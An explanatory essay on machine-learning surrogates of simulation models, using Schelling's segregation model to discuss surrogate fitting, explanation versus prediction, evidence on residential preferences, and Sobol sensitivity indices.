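# Machine-learning surrogates of simulation models: understanding of mechanisms or input-output fits

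## What is a surrogate, and what counts as understanding a simulation?

A simulation model, or simulator, is a computer program that uses stated rules or equations to calculate how a system evolves. The first ones appeared in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013). Researchers now use them to study storms, galaxies, epidemics and cities, often because they cannot experiment on the real systems.

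Many simulators are slow, and learning how the results depend on a handful of settings may take many thousands of runs. Researchers often run the simulator a limited number of times instead and train a machine-learning model on the results. The trained model is called a surrogate (climate scientists and cosmologists usually say "emulator"). It estimates what the simulator would produce for new settings, typically in a fraction of a second.

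A good surrogate can replace the simulator when only the result matters, as in a search for the aircraft design that burns the least fuel. It is less clear what a surrogate offers someone who wants to know why the simulator produced that result. The surrogate reproduces which outputs go with which inputs. The simulator also computes the steps in between, and an explanation usually has to come from those steps.

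### Two kinds of simulation

Equation-based simulators start from a theory. A storm simulator uses fluid dynamics, treating the air as a continuous medium, dividing space and time into small steps, and computing approximate values for each. A galaxy simulator tracks many separate bodies as they pull on one another. Agent-based models have no equation for the whole system. The programmer writes local rules for individuals, such as households, drivers or infected people, lets them interact, and observes the resulting pattern. Social scientists, epidemiologists and ecologists use these models most, and social scientists in particular seldom have an established quantitative theory to start from.

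This difference matters a good deal for explanation but hardly at all for building a surrogate. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) treats both kinds of simulator as mappings from inputs to outputs, and the same fitting methods work on either. The motive for building a surrogate is also the same. *Simulation Intelligence* (Lavin, Krakauer and colleagues, 2021) begins its list of what holds simulators back with the amount of computation they need, which limits the detail, the physics and the number of runs.

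### Schelling's segregation model

Probably the best-known agent-based model is also one of the simplest. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know how much segregation could arise from individual choices alone, with nobody organising it. Schelling (1969), in *Models of Segregation*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, presented the idea, and Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, set out the rules and results at length. He worked by hand, and told readers that a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and a big sheet of paper would be enough to check him. The basic version goes like this:

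1. Draw a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, 208 squares in all.
2. Scatter 138 counters on it at random, in equal numbers of two kinds, "stars" and "zeros". About a third of the squares stay empty.
3. Count as a counter's neighbours whatever counters sit on the eight squares around it (five at the edge of the board, three in a corner).
4. Call a counter content if at least half of its neighbours are of its own kind, and discontented otherwise.
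5. Take the discontented counters in some order and move each to the nearest empty square where it would be content, measuring distance in squares across and down.
6. Every move changes the neighbourhoods of other counters, so check the board again and keep moving until no counter is discontented.

In Schelling's model, no counter's rule required more than half of its neighbours to be of its own kind. In his starting layout, 43 counters were discontented, and on average 53 percent of a zero's neighbours were zeros and 46 percent of a star's were stars. When the moving stopped, those averages had risen to five-sixths for zeros and four-fifths for stars, and the number of counters with no neighbour of the other kind had risen from 13 to 54. Moving the counters in a different order from the same start produced a different and even more segregated map, in which about 90 percent of the average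 neighbourhood was of one kind.

The share of like neighbours that agents demand strongly affects segregation. When Schelling lowered it from a half to about a third, segregation was slight. There were fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one, compared with more than four when the share was a half or higher.

Programmers today often run a looser variant. Hayes (2013) describes one, a demonstration program in the NetLogo simulation software. Its grid has a few thousand sites, and a threshold τ replaces the fixed demand for half. Each unhappy agent jumps to a random vacant site, whether or not it will be better off there.

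### How to build a surrogate

A simulator is a function, y = f(x), where x is the list of settings (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) and y is the result of interest. We usually can't write f as a formula, but we can evaluate it by running the program. The surrogate is another function, f̂ (read "f-hat"), that takes little computation to evaluate and should satisfy f̂(x) ≈ f(x).

*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025) uses a fairly typical procedure to fit surrogates to a version of Schelling's model. The input x had five entries: the number of kinds of agent (2 to 5), the fraction of occupied cells, the edge length of the grid (10 to 40 cells), the distance over which agents perceive their neighbours, and an "intolerance threshold". An agent is happy when its share of unlike neighbours is below that threshold, so a higher value makes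 agents easier to satisfy, despite the name. One output was whether the simulation settled within 1,000 rounds. The other measured how dispersed each kind is, by dividing the number of unlike or empty cells around each agent by the number of like ones and averaging over all agents.

Building a surrogate starts with choosing which settings to simulate, because the simulation runs take the most computation. Trying ten values of each of the five settings in every combination would take 100,000 combinations. Latin hypercube sampling needs far fewer. To place 200 points, it divides the range of each setting into 200 equal slices and puts exactly one point in each slice. This covers the full range of each setting, however many settings there are, although whole-number settings, such as the number of kinds, have to repeat values. Points along the diagonal would also satisfy this rule but leave almost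 all of the space empty, so software searches among the permitted layouts for a well-spaced one, as Saves and colleagues did for their 200 points.

The next step is to run the simulator at each point. Schelling's model starts from a random layout, so two runs with identical settings give different results. Saves and colleagues ran each point five times and averaged the results, which reduced the typical error of the average to about 4 percent for the dispersion measure. Single runs took from three seconds to half an hour, and all thousand took about a day and a half. At that pace, the full grid with five runs per setting would have taken about two years.

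Then comes the fitting. Almost any machine-learning method can serve, and four families come up again and again:

- A polynomial is a formula of fixed shape. With two settings it might be f̂(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₁² + β₄x₂² + β₅x₁x₂, and fitting means finding the six coefficients β that bring the formula closest to the runs.
- A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of if-then splits (is the density above 0.6? is the threshold below 0.3?) grown on a different random sample of the runs. Its predictions change in small steps, not smoothly.
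- A Gaussian process starts from a probability distribution over possible functions, normally one in which similar settings give similar results, and updates that distribution on the runs. It returns a best estimate and also a margin of error, which widens far from any run.
- A neural network passes the settings through layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed curve to it. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the runs.

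None of these methods is best for every simulator. Smooth methods tend to suit physical simulations, but Palar and colleagues cite a case in which a random forest beat a Gaussian process on an antenna design problem with 13 settings.

Last, the builder tests the surrogate on runs that played no part in the fitting. Saves and colleagues fitted on 50 of their points and held back the other 150, an unusually hard split, because they wanted to know how far a small sample would go. The standard score is the root-mean-square error over the m held-out points:

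RMSE = √[ (1/m) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ))² ]

Here yᵢ is the simulator's output at point i and f̂(xᵢ) is the surrogate's prediction. The RMSE has the same units as y, and squaring makes large misses count for more. If three predictions miss by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, the average miss is 0.2 but the RMSE is about 0.24. Whether that is good depends on how much y varies across settings and between repeated runs at the same setting. Because the held-out points come from the same ranges as the training points, a low RMSE is evidence of accuracy only within those ranges. Palar and colleagues warn that accuracy may drop outside them.

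### Readable surrogates, and the reverse use of the word

Some surrogates are simple enough to read. In a linear one, f̂(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, the coefficient β₁ is the change in the predicted result for each unit increase in x₁, whatever the other settings are. A single small decision tree is also readable, as a list of if-then rules, but a forest of several hundred trees is not.

Surrogates that are easier to read are usually less flexible. Schelling found that segregation rises steeply as the demand for like neighbours goes from about 35 to 50 percent, and a straight line would spread that rise over the whole range. A formula can also be easy to read while its behaviour is hard to understand. Palar and colleagues give the example of the Lorenz system, whose short, fully transparent equations produce chaotic behaviour.

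In machine learning, "surrogate" often means a simple model that helps people understand an opaque one. Researchers start with an opaque model f, such as a neural network that predicts diabetes risk, and fit a simple model M to it, perhaps a small decision tree, so that M(x) ≈ f(x) and people can see roughly which features drive the predictions. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, calls these models of models and insists that they cannot serve their purpose if they are black boxes themselves. A simulation surrogate, by contrast, needs to be fast and accurate but can be opaque. The two uses can also be combined. A researcher might train a neural network on a simulator and then fit a small tree to the network, in which case the tree approximates an approximation of the simulator.

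### From surrogate to simulator to world

A surrogate approximates a simulator, and the simulator, if it represents anything, approximates some part of the world. Either approximation can be poor while the other is good. Saves and colleagues list assumptions, simplifications, uncertain parameters and numerical error as sources of error in the simulator, to which the surrogate adds error from learning the simulator's input-output function f from a finite set of runs.

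This is easy to miss because "validation" has two meanings. Engineers who check simulators distinguish verification, which tests whether the program solves the model's equations accurately, from validation, which tests whether the model represents the real system well enough for its purpose. Surrogate builders use "validation" to mean testing the surrogate on held-out runs of the simulator. A surrogate of Schelling's model could reach an RMSE of zero on that test without using any data about Chicago.

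One might hope to understand why the simulator's rules and settings produce clusters, or why people in actual American cities live so separately. Schelling wrote that his numbers referred only to an artificial checkerboard. He left out organised discrimination and sorting by income, and acknowledged that either might matter more than the process he modelled. His model shows at most how segregation could arise, and philosophers disagree about how much that explains.

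Problems in the simulator also carry over to whatever researchers build on it. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, examined proposals to use machine learning to make images of black holes and infer their properties. They traced the extra problems they found in some of these proposals to the underlying simulations of hot plasma, not to the opacity of the machine learning. Those simulations are biased and, for the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, poorly understood.

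### Mechanism, understanding and opacity

The mechanism of an outcome is the parts and interactions that produce it. In Schelling's model, the parts are the counters and squares, and the counters interact by moving. When a star moves, the stars around its old square lose a like neighbour, and some become discontented too. Near its new square, stars gain a like neighbour and zeros gain an unlike one, which may make a zero move.

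Schelling used this to explain the steep rise in segregation. A higher demand has three effects that compound: more counters are discontented at the start, each counter that moves ends up among more of its own kind, and each move makes more of the previously content counters discontented.

Explanatory understanding is knowing why something happens, well enough to say what would happen if the causes were different. Páez describes understanding in similarly practical terms, as an ability to use and manipulate a system and to make inferences about it, though theories of understanding differ on much else. In Schelling's experiments, when one kind became a small minority, its clusters grew, though one might expect them to shrink. Small minorities rarely have enough members together by chance to make a satisfactory neighbourhood, so all the discontented members converge on the few such places that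 exist. Someone could work out this result by understanding how the moves work, but not by knowing only the results for equal numbers.

A computation is epistemically opaque when a person cannot follow or survey its steps. The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the idea into the debate on simulations. On his definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements. Eric Winsberg, writing about climate models, uses a looser notion, on which modellers do not always know which features of a model account for its successes and failures.

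The same program can be more opaque under one of these notions than under the other. Schelling's rules are short and any single move is easy to check, but a run with thousands of agents contains too many moves for anyone to follow. That run is opaque by Humphreys's standard but much less so by Winsberg's, since Schelling could say which features of the rules produced the result. A neural-network surrogate trained on such runs adds opacity of its own. Doboszewski and Elder cite Beisbart and Räz, who argue that no human could follow, in reasonable time, either the computations that train such a network or those that lead from an input to an output. Many philosophers think opacity makes a model harder to trust and harder to learn from, though Doboszewski and Elder regard both points as controversial.

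### Three questions to ask of a surrogate

These definitions leave three questions to ask of any surrogate, and a yes to one does not settle the others:

1. Does it match the simulator's outputs on runs it has not seen?
2. Does it still give the right answer when something changes?
3. Does it let a person say how the outcome comes about?

Held-out runs settle the matter of matching, at least within the sampled ranges.

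A user can query f̂ about the effect of raising the density of agents from 0.6 to 0.7, because density is one of its inputs. But suppose the rule changes so that discontented counters move to a random empty square instead of the nearest satisfactory one. This takes only a small edit to the simulator's code, but f̂ can't represent the change, because every training run used the old rule and no input stands for it. The surrogate will keep returning the old answer, and the user can't detect the problem from its held-out error.

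One of Schelling's experiments shows why matching an outcome is not enough to understand how it comes about. Under his original rule, counters leave when the other kind outnumbers their own. He replaced this with a rule under which each counter looks only for three of its own kind on the eight squares around it, and counters of the other kind count the same as empty squares. Just over 75 percent of neighbours ended up alike and 38 percent of counters had no unlike neighbour, which he judged comparable to the original result. Modellers call this equifinality, the production of the same outcome by different mechanisms or settings. A surrogate fitted to the degree of segregation under either rule would return similar numbers in this case, and no one could tell from those numbers which rule was at work. Schelling wrote of real neighbourhoods that "Inferences about individual motives can usually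 not be drawn from aggregate patterns."

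## Do simulations of complex systems explain, or only predict?

Schelling's two rules produce similar results, which is a problem for the simulator as much as for a surrogate. A surrogate learns only from the simulator's runs, so if those runs don't explain why real cities are segregated, the surrogate won't either. Social scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1990s about how much such runs explain.

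### Growing a pattern

Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell, who popularised the term "artificial societies", held that a researcher explains a social pattern by growing it in a simulation. The researcher puts simulated people in an environment, lets them interact by simple local rules without central control, and sees whether the pattern forms. Epstein (1999) made this a motto in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." In logical notation, this is ∀x(¬Gx ⊃ ¬Ex), meaning that for every pattern x, if nobody has grown x, nobody has explained x.

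Epstein was criticizing the way economists and game theorists often explain a pattern by showing that it is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no individual would gain by changing only their own behavior. Schelling's finished board is stable in much this sense, since everyone represented on it is content to stay where they are. This explains why the clusters last, but Epstein also wanted to explain how a scattered population could form them on a realistic timescale.

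The motto makes growing a pattern necessary for explaining it, but Epstein denied that it is sufficient. His example is Barnsley's fern, a mathematical procedure that draws a convincing black spleenwort fern. It draws the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a bit of root, then returns to the tip, which is not how any plant grows. A set of rules that produces the right pattern is therefore only a candidate explanation. If several sets do equally well, researchers have to find out which is right, perhaps in a psychology laboratory. *ABM fundamentalism* (2016) criticizes the necessity claim, reading the motto as a condition on social explanation in general. Epstein's 1999 wording is easier to defend because it covers only how patterns form.

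Epstein added in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science* (2005) that every run of such a model is a deduction. The program starts from stated conditions and applies stated rules to reach a result, as a proof moves from axioms to a theorem. This holds even when a model uses chance, because a computer calculates its "random" numbers from a starting value, and the same starting value gives the same run. As an example, he imagines two white and two black agents on a line of four positions. Eight of the 24 possible arrangements put the two whites together and the two blacks together, and a model of segregation succeeds if its rules lead to any of the eight. Such success can mean little, since shuffling the agents at random would segregate them a third of the time.

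### A possible cause and the actual one

Philosophers distinguish how-possibly explanations, which show how an outcome could arise, from how-actually explanations, which need evidence that it did arise that way. The best-known dispute over which kind agent-based models provide is about an archaeological case.

The Ancestral Puebloans, often called the Anasazi, farmed Long House Valley in Arizona from about 800 to 1300 and then left. Epstein, Axtell and their collaborators reconstructed the valley's soil, water and droughts, placed simulated households in it, and gave them simple rules for choosing fields and homes. The simulated population rose and fell at roughly the right times, but it was too large, and some households stayed after 1300. A later version with more varied households fitted better but still left people in the valley after 1300. Epstein found this failure informative because,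 if the valley could still have fed people, then perhaps something other than a food shortage drove the last of them out.

In *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies*, Grüne-Yanoff denies that this explains the valley's history. He compares it with engineers' simulations of car crashes. The engineers divide a car into small cells, measure the material in each, and compute the forces from the laws of mechanics, which they have excellent independent reasons to believe. Nobody has comparable evidence for the households' rules. The Puebloans left no record of how they made decisions, and small farming societies today differ widely in how far they cooperate and share. The good fit can't make up for this, because indefinitely many other rules would fit about as well. For example, modelling individuals of varying ages instead of households gave similar results.

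Epstein fell back on the claim that the model is at least a candidate explanation. He had called the prospect of many competing accounts "an embarrassment of riches", whereas Grüne-Yanoff considers this abundance "not an asset, but an embarrassment". Narrowing the possibilities to two or three would be progress, but a model that can reproduce the history in thousands of ways gives no basis for choosing among them.

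He grants that such models can provide a possible *functional* analysis, an account of what jobs the parts of a system must together do, which leaves open what does each job. In his example from early climate research, modellers built a simulation of the atmosphere from six basic equations, and after about four simulated weeks it collapsed into chaos. They stabilised it by assuming that the atmosphere conserves its kinetic energy, which is false, since friction turns some of that energy into heat. From the repair they could infer that something in the real atmosphere damps the instability, but not what it is.

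Grüne-Yanoff's argument is strongest when researchers can't get evidence about the behavioral rules, as with people who vanished seven centuries ago. City dwellers are easier to study because researchers can ask them where they would live and record where they move.

### What later evidence added to Schelling's model

Schelling's model is a standard example of a how-possibly explanation. According to *What are General Models About*, several philosophers and social scientists value it for showing how segregation could come about, without showing how it did in any real city. Clark and Fossett (2008), in *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model*, report that until the 1980s and 1990s most social scientists attributed segregation mainly to housing discrimination, principally by whites. If mild preferences can produce the same pattern, the pattern alone doesn't prove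 discrimination. Ylikoski and Aydinonat (2011), in *Understanding with theoretical models*, argue that a model like Schelling's adds to a "menu of possible explanations" and can improve understanding even of cases that its mechanism did not cause. An online notebook entry, *The Schelling Model* (2012), admires the model but holds that it has "absolutely nothing to do with" the origins of American segregation.

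To show that residential preferences did cause segregation, and not only that they could, researchers needed to know what people wanted. In Detroit, interviewers showed people drawings of fifteen houses, with the respondent's own in the middle, and varied the race of the neighbours. In 1976 about 71 percent of white respondents said they would move into an area that was 7 percent Black, half into one that was 21 percent Black, and only 16 percent into one that was 57 percent Black. By 1992 the last figure had risen to about 28 percent. Almost all Black respondents strongly preferred areas where neither group had an overwhelming majority.

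Clark and Fossett report a similar exercise in Los Angeles, where respondents filled in their ideal neighbourhood. Sixty percent of Black respondents, 66 percent of Hispanic, 72 percent of white and 75 percent of Asian respondents wanted at least three of the eight adjacent homes to belong to their own group. Clark and Fossett conclude that no single mix could satisfy everyone. But three in eight is 37.5 percent, close to the point where segregation in Schelling's model starts to rise steeply, so fairly small differences in what people really want could matter a great deal.

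The shape of the preference might matter as well. In Schelling's model, a neighbourhood with 49 percent like neighbours is no better than one with none, and one with 50 percent is as good as one with 100. Bruch and Mare (2006), in *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*, replaced this threshold with a preference that rises smoothly with the share of like neighbours, on a grid of 250,000 homes. The city became highly segregated with the threshold, but with the smooth preference a standard segregation index, which runs from 0 to 1, levelled off at around 0.1. Since the survey answers looked smooth, they concluded that preferences alone might not account for the segregation of American cities.

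Part of that result came from a programming error. Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, found that smooth preferences also segregate a city when they are strong enough relative to chance. Bruch and Mare (2008), who had found the error while preparing their software for release, agreed in *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*. With the code corrected, the preferences people stated in Detroit were consistent with high segregation. Bruch and Mare still maintain that the shape of preferences matters. In their account, a few unlikely moves under a smooth preference make an area slightly more attractive to others of the same group, and when preferences are weak, these small changes can add up to integration.

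Schelling had two theories of segregation. In the less famous one, residents care only about the make-up of their own neighbourhood, while in the checkerboard model they also respond to adjacent areas. *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change* (Davis, Easton and Thies, 2025) derives what each theory implies for a city map. If nearby areas don't matter, racial clusters should arise only by chance. If they do, clusters should be prominent and racial change should concentrate at their edges. Census data for more than 100 American metropolitan areas from 1970 to 2000 fit the checkerboard model. The data gave less support to "tipping", the idea that white residents leave in large numbers once the minority share passes a critical point. The tipping effect was zero or small in urban areas far from existing minority clusters, and averaged only about 5 percent beside them. Both theories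 assume racial preferences, so the data could favour one over the other without showing that preferences, rather than discrimination, caused the pattern.

In *Preferences over the Racial Composition of Neighborhoods*, Davis, Gregory and Hartley (2025) estimated preferences from actual moves in 197 metropolitan areas. People may also choose a neighborhood for its parks or views, which can be correlated with its racial composition. The estimates therefore rely on differences between cities, because similar terrain attracts similar kinds of household everywhere, but cities differ in how many households of each kind they have. They found that many kinds of household strongly prefer to live mostly or entirely among their own race. The credit records they used do not give race, so the economists inferred it from the census block where each household first appeared. By their calculation, this biases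 the estimates away from finding such preferences.

There is good evidence for the main assumption of Schelling's model and for the spatial pattern it implies, but much less evidence that this mechanism alone produces segregation. Clark and Fossett concede that, without experiments, neither those who stress preferences nor those who stress discrimination can establish how much each contributes in real cities. Other versions of the model produce the same clusters. *Sensemaking of causality in agent-based models* (Antosz, Szczepanska and colleagues, 2022) describes one by Nigel Gilbert in which crime affects house prices and prices limit where people can move.

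### Is explaining the same as predicting?

Epstein's view of a run as a deduction resembles an account of explanation that the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave in 1948. They argued that to explain an event is to derive a description of it from general laws and particular circumstances. The same derivation is an explanation if given after the event and a prediction if given before it. The claim that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in timing is called the symmetry thesis. Hempel later defended the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but left open whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

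Michael Scriven attacked the first claim in 1959. Paresis, a form of paralysis with dementia, occurs only in people with untreated syphilis, but most people with untreated syphilis never get it. Scriven argued that syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, even though no doctor could have predicted it from the syphilis. Hempel answered that syphilis alone can't be an adequate explanation because paresis is such a rare consequence of it. This reply preserves the thesis, but doctors would have to stop calling many ordinary causes explanations.

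A simulation may predict a system's behavior without explaining it. A storm often follows a sharp fall in a barometer's reading, so the reading is a good basis for prediction, but it doesn't explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Forcing the needle down does not bring on bad weather, whereas someone who understood the storm could say what would happen if the pressure itself were different. Similarly, a simulator with the right outputs and the wrong rules may forecast well as long as conditions stay the same, but nobody can learn from it what a change in the real causes would do.

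Epstein returned to the subject in *Why Model?* (2008), which gives sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model, the first of which is to explain. Plate tectonics surely explains earthquakes, he wrote, but does not let anyone predict when and where the next one will strike. Nicholas Thompson and Patrick Derr replied the next year, in *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict*, that a good explanation yields predictions. Klaus Troitzsch, in another reply, distinguished between asking what kinds of behaviour a system can show and asking what state it will reach next.

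Troitzsch's distinction resolves much of the disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise separates point predictions, such as a planet's position on a given date, from predictions of a range and predictions about the tendencies of a whole system. Plate tectonics gives no date for the next earthquake but does imply that most will occur along the edges of plates, so finding them scattered evenly over the globe would be a reason to doubt it. Similarly, Schelling's rules alone don't determine which squares the stars will end up on, since a different order of moves gives a different map, but they do imply that a higher demand for like neighbours will give bigger clusters. Explanations that predict nothing are hard to find, and Epstein's examples show only that an explanation need not yield the particular prediction people want.

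### Two aims in statistics

Statisticians have had a similar argument. *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), by Leo Breiman, the inventor of random forests, describes two ways of treating data. In the first, the statistician assumes a simple random process that might have generated the data and estimates its parameters. In the second, the statistician treats the process as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts its output. Breiman thought statisticians relied far too heavily on the first. He argued that a simple model that predicts badly gives unreliable information about nature, however easy it is to interpret. He also noticed that very different models often predict almost equally well, in which case accurate prediction can't show which one is right. Grüne-Yanoff's complaint about agents' rules has the same basis.

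Galit Shmueli, in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), explained why the two aims can call for different models even when the statistician knows the truth. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

expected error = σ² + bias² + variance

Here σ² is noise that no model can remove, bias is how far the fitted model is off on average, and variance is how much it would change if fitted to a different sample. A researcher looking for causes wants no bias, while a forecaster will accept some if the variance falls by more than the bias adds to the error.

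Suppose that y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise, where the two causes are unrelated. Estimating β₂ from n observations adds roughly σ²/n to the squared prediction error, where σ² is the variance of the noise. Leaving x₂ out adds β₂² times the variance of x₂. If both variances are 1 and β₂ is 0.1, leaving x₂ out adds 0.01. With 50 observations, including x₂ adds roughly 0.02, so the false model that omits it predicts better. With 200 observations, including x₂ adds only about 0.005, so the true model predicts better. Shmueli's conflict between explanation and prediction is real, but in this example it disappears with enough data.

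Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and colleagues proposed combining the two aims in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (2021). They sort studies by whether they aim to estimate particular effects or predict outcomes, and by whether the results should hold only under present conditions or also after something changes. Ordinary machine learning predicts outcomes under present conditions, while causal studies estimate particular effects of a change. Few studies predict outcomes after a change, and Hofman and colleagues argue for more of these, which they call integrative modelling.

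The 2025 study of 197 metropolitan areas comes close to this. Using the preferences they had estimated, Davis, Gregory and Hartley simulated what would happen if every subsidised low-income housing development grew by 10 percent, with new tenants who matched the racial mix of the area's low-income households. Integration would increase if nobody else moved, but in every area they simulated, other households moved in response and segregation ended up much higher. When they weakened the preferences in the model, many areas ended up more integrated than they began. Simulations of this kind both explain and forecast, because they give a reason for the outcome and a city that tried the policy could prove them wrong. So far, they have not been tested as forecasts.

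Wendy Parker, a philosopher who works on climate modelling, holds an adequacy-for-purpose view, on which a model should be judged by whether it is good enough for a particular purpose, given who will use it, by what method and in what circumstances. A model seldom has to be true in every detail to meet this standard, but it usually needs more than a good fit to past data. The Long House Valley model may well be adequate for testing whether food shortage alone could have emptied the valley, but inadequate for showing how its households made decisions.

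### Does understanding cost accuracy?

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks the conflict between prediction and understanding does not come only from a shortage of data. In *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, Chirimuuta (2018) argues that as models of the brain have become better at prediction, they have provided less understanding. She takes her test of understanding from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. Schelling's model passes this test, because someone who sees why one counter's move can lead others to move can work out roughly what will happen if each counter needs more neighbours of its own kind.

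One of her cases is the decoder, a program that translates recordings from the brain's motor cortex into the movement of a cursor or robotic arm. For nearly three decades researchers could use a simple one, which pooled the activity of many neurons to find the intended movement. It assumed that each neuron has a preferred direction, with a firing rate that falls along a cosine curve as the intended movement turns away from it, and that the preferred directions are spread evenly. Neuroscientists now think both assumptions are false, but the decoder was easy to understand. Later decoders add statistical methods that predict each movement partly from the path so far, and those that use artificial neural networks are more complex still. Accuracy has risen, but even the builders often can't say how a trained network reaches its answer.

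She argues that the more accurate models predict better because they capture the relationships in the data more faithfully. If they give less understanding, then understanding can't simply be a matter of representing nature as accurately as possible. She prefers the view that understanding is partly a skill and that simplified, strictly false models can provide it.

Her own historical account is evidence against treating the trade-off as a law. Until recently, she notes, explanation, prediction and understanding went together in the study of vision and movement, where simple linear models often predicted well within a limited range of experiments. A decoder's accuracy also depends on how it is used. The old decoder assumed evenly spread directions, which clearly reduced its accuracy when researchers reconstructed movements from stored recordings. When a person used the device, the brain adjusted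 and compensated for the error.

Some models clearly both predict and explain. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* cites Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse, which have four variables. The equations reproduce the shape of the impulse and also explain it, because they show how sodium flowing in quickly and potassium flowing out slowly together produce the spike. On Grüne-Yanoff's account, car-crash simulations also do both.

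The same article describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues computed tens of millions of planetary orbits from Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, on the results. The network predicted future positions very accurately, but when they adapted it to give the force of gravity, its answers were nonsense and implied different laws for different subsets of the data. The experiment shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee understanding. It is not evidence that understanding requires giving up accuracy, though people could easily read it that way, because Newton's law generated every orbit in the data, and someone who knew that law would have predicted them at least as well as the network did.

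No surrogate can reproduce a simulator's results more accurately than the simulator itself, so replacing the simulator with a neural network gains only speed and loses readable rules. The exchange is often sensible, and the simulator remains available to anyone who wants to examine its rules.

The harder cases are those where nobody knows a short law. Hansen and Succi (2026), in *A new kind of science*, point out that AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, gives no insight into the steps by which a protein folds, which matter for treating some neurological diseases. They measure a theory by how many data points it accounts for per adjustable parameter. Newton's law of gravity needs a single measured constant, while the largest neural networks have hundreds of billions of parameters. They prefer to combine simulation based on physical insight with machine learning's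 ability to search spaces with very many dimensions.

The trade-off between predictive accuracy and intelligibility holds for current models of proteins and brains. It would be unavoidable only if no account short enough for a person to grasp could predict as well as the networks, and nobody has shown that. According to de Regt, intelligibility also depends on the skills and background knowledge of the scientists using a theory, so a network that baffles its builders today might make more sense to people with better tools for studying it.

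## What does ranking a simulation's parameters show?

A surrogate takes almost no time to run, so researchers can run it at thousands of settings and work out how much the result depends on each parameter, even when nobody can follow how the surrogate reaches its answers. They usually publish a ranking of the parameters, with a score for each called parameter importance. Palar and colleagues recommend adding methods like this because a surrogate used alone obscures how a simulation's inputs produce its results.

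There are several ways to compute importance, and they don't all measure the same thing.

### Sobol indices

The best-established scores carry the name of the mathematician Ilya Sobol. They divide up variance, the usual measure of how widely a quantity spreads around its average. Suppose a researcher draws the inputs X₁, …, Xₙ at random, each independently of the others, and records the result Y every time. The first-order index of input i is

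Sᵢ = Var( E[Y | Xᵢ] ) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average of Y when Xᵢ is fixed and everything else varies. The index shows how much that average moves as Xᵢ takes its different values, as a share of all the variation in Y. The total index is

Tᵢ = E[ Var(Y | X₋ᵢ) ] / Var(Y)

where X₋ᵢ means all the inputs except Xᵢ. This time the researcher holds the others fixed, sees how much Y still varies when only Xᵢ changes, and averages that over the settings of the others.

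The first-order index measures the share of the output's variance due to an input alone, and the total index adds every interaction involving that input. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) treats a large gap between the two as a sign of strong interactions, and close values as a sign of none. When the inputs are independent, the contributions of individual inputs and their interactions add up to the whole variance. The total indices can add up to more than 1, because an interaction between two inputs counts towards both.

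### Four examples by hand

Let a and b be independent inputs with mean zero and variance 1, and let the simulator return Y = a + 2b. Doubling a quantity multiplies its variance by four, so Var(Y) = 1 + 4 = 5. If a is fixed, the average of Y is a, because 2b averages to zero. The variance of a is 1, so the first-order index of a is 1/5, or 0.2. If b is fixed, the average of Y is 2b, which has variance 4, so the first-order index of b is 4/5, or 0.8. Each input's total index equals its first-order index because a and b don't interact.

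Three variations give these results:

| Simulator | Variance of a | Var(Y) | First-order index, a | First-order index, b | Total index, a | Total index, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + 2b | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| a − 2b | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| a + 2b | 16 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| a · b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Changing a simulator from Y = a + 2b to Y = a − 2b reverses the effect of b but leaves every sensitivity index unchanged, because 2b and −2b have the same variance. The indices therefore don't show whether raising or lowering b would increase Y.

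Letting a vary more widely, with a variance of 16, reverses the ranking, even though one more unit of a still adds one to Y and one more unit of b still adds two. A Sobol index therefore depends on the ranges chosen for a simulator's inputs as well as on the simulator.

In *From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates*, Saves, Mastio and colleagues (2026) simulated foxes hunting bandicoots on patchy grassland, with 13 parameters, to see when both species survive. They first used a simpler method that fits a linear formula and divides the variance it captures among the parameters. The share of grassland open to human hunting ranked first, with 25.7 percent of the variance. They then narrowed the ranges of three parameters to focus on the region where the outcome was uncertain, which cut the range for the hunting share from 0–100 percent of the grassland to 0–30 percent. In the new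 runs, the same kind of analysis gave the hunting share 3 percent of the variance, although the rules for foxes and bandicoots had not changed.

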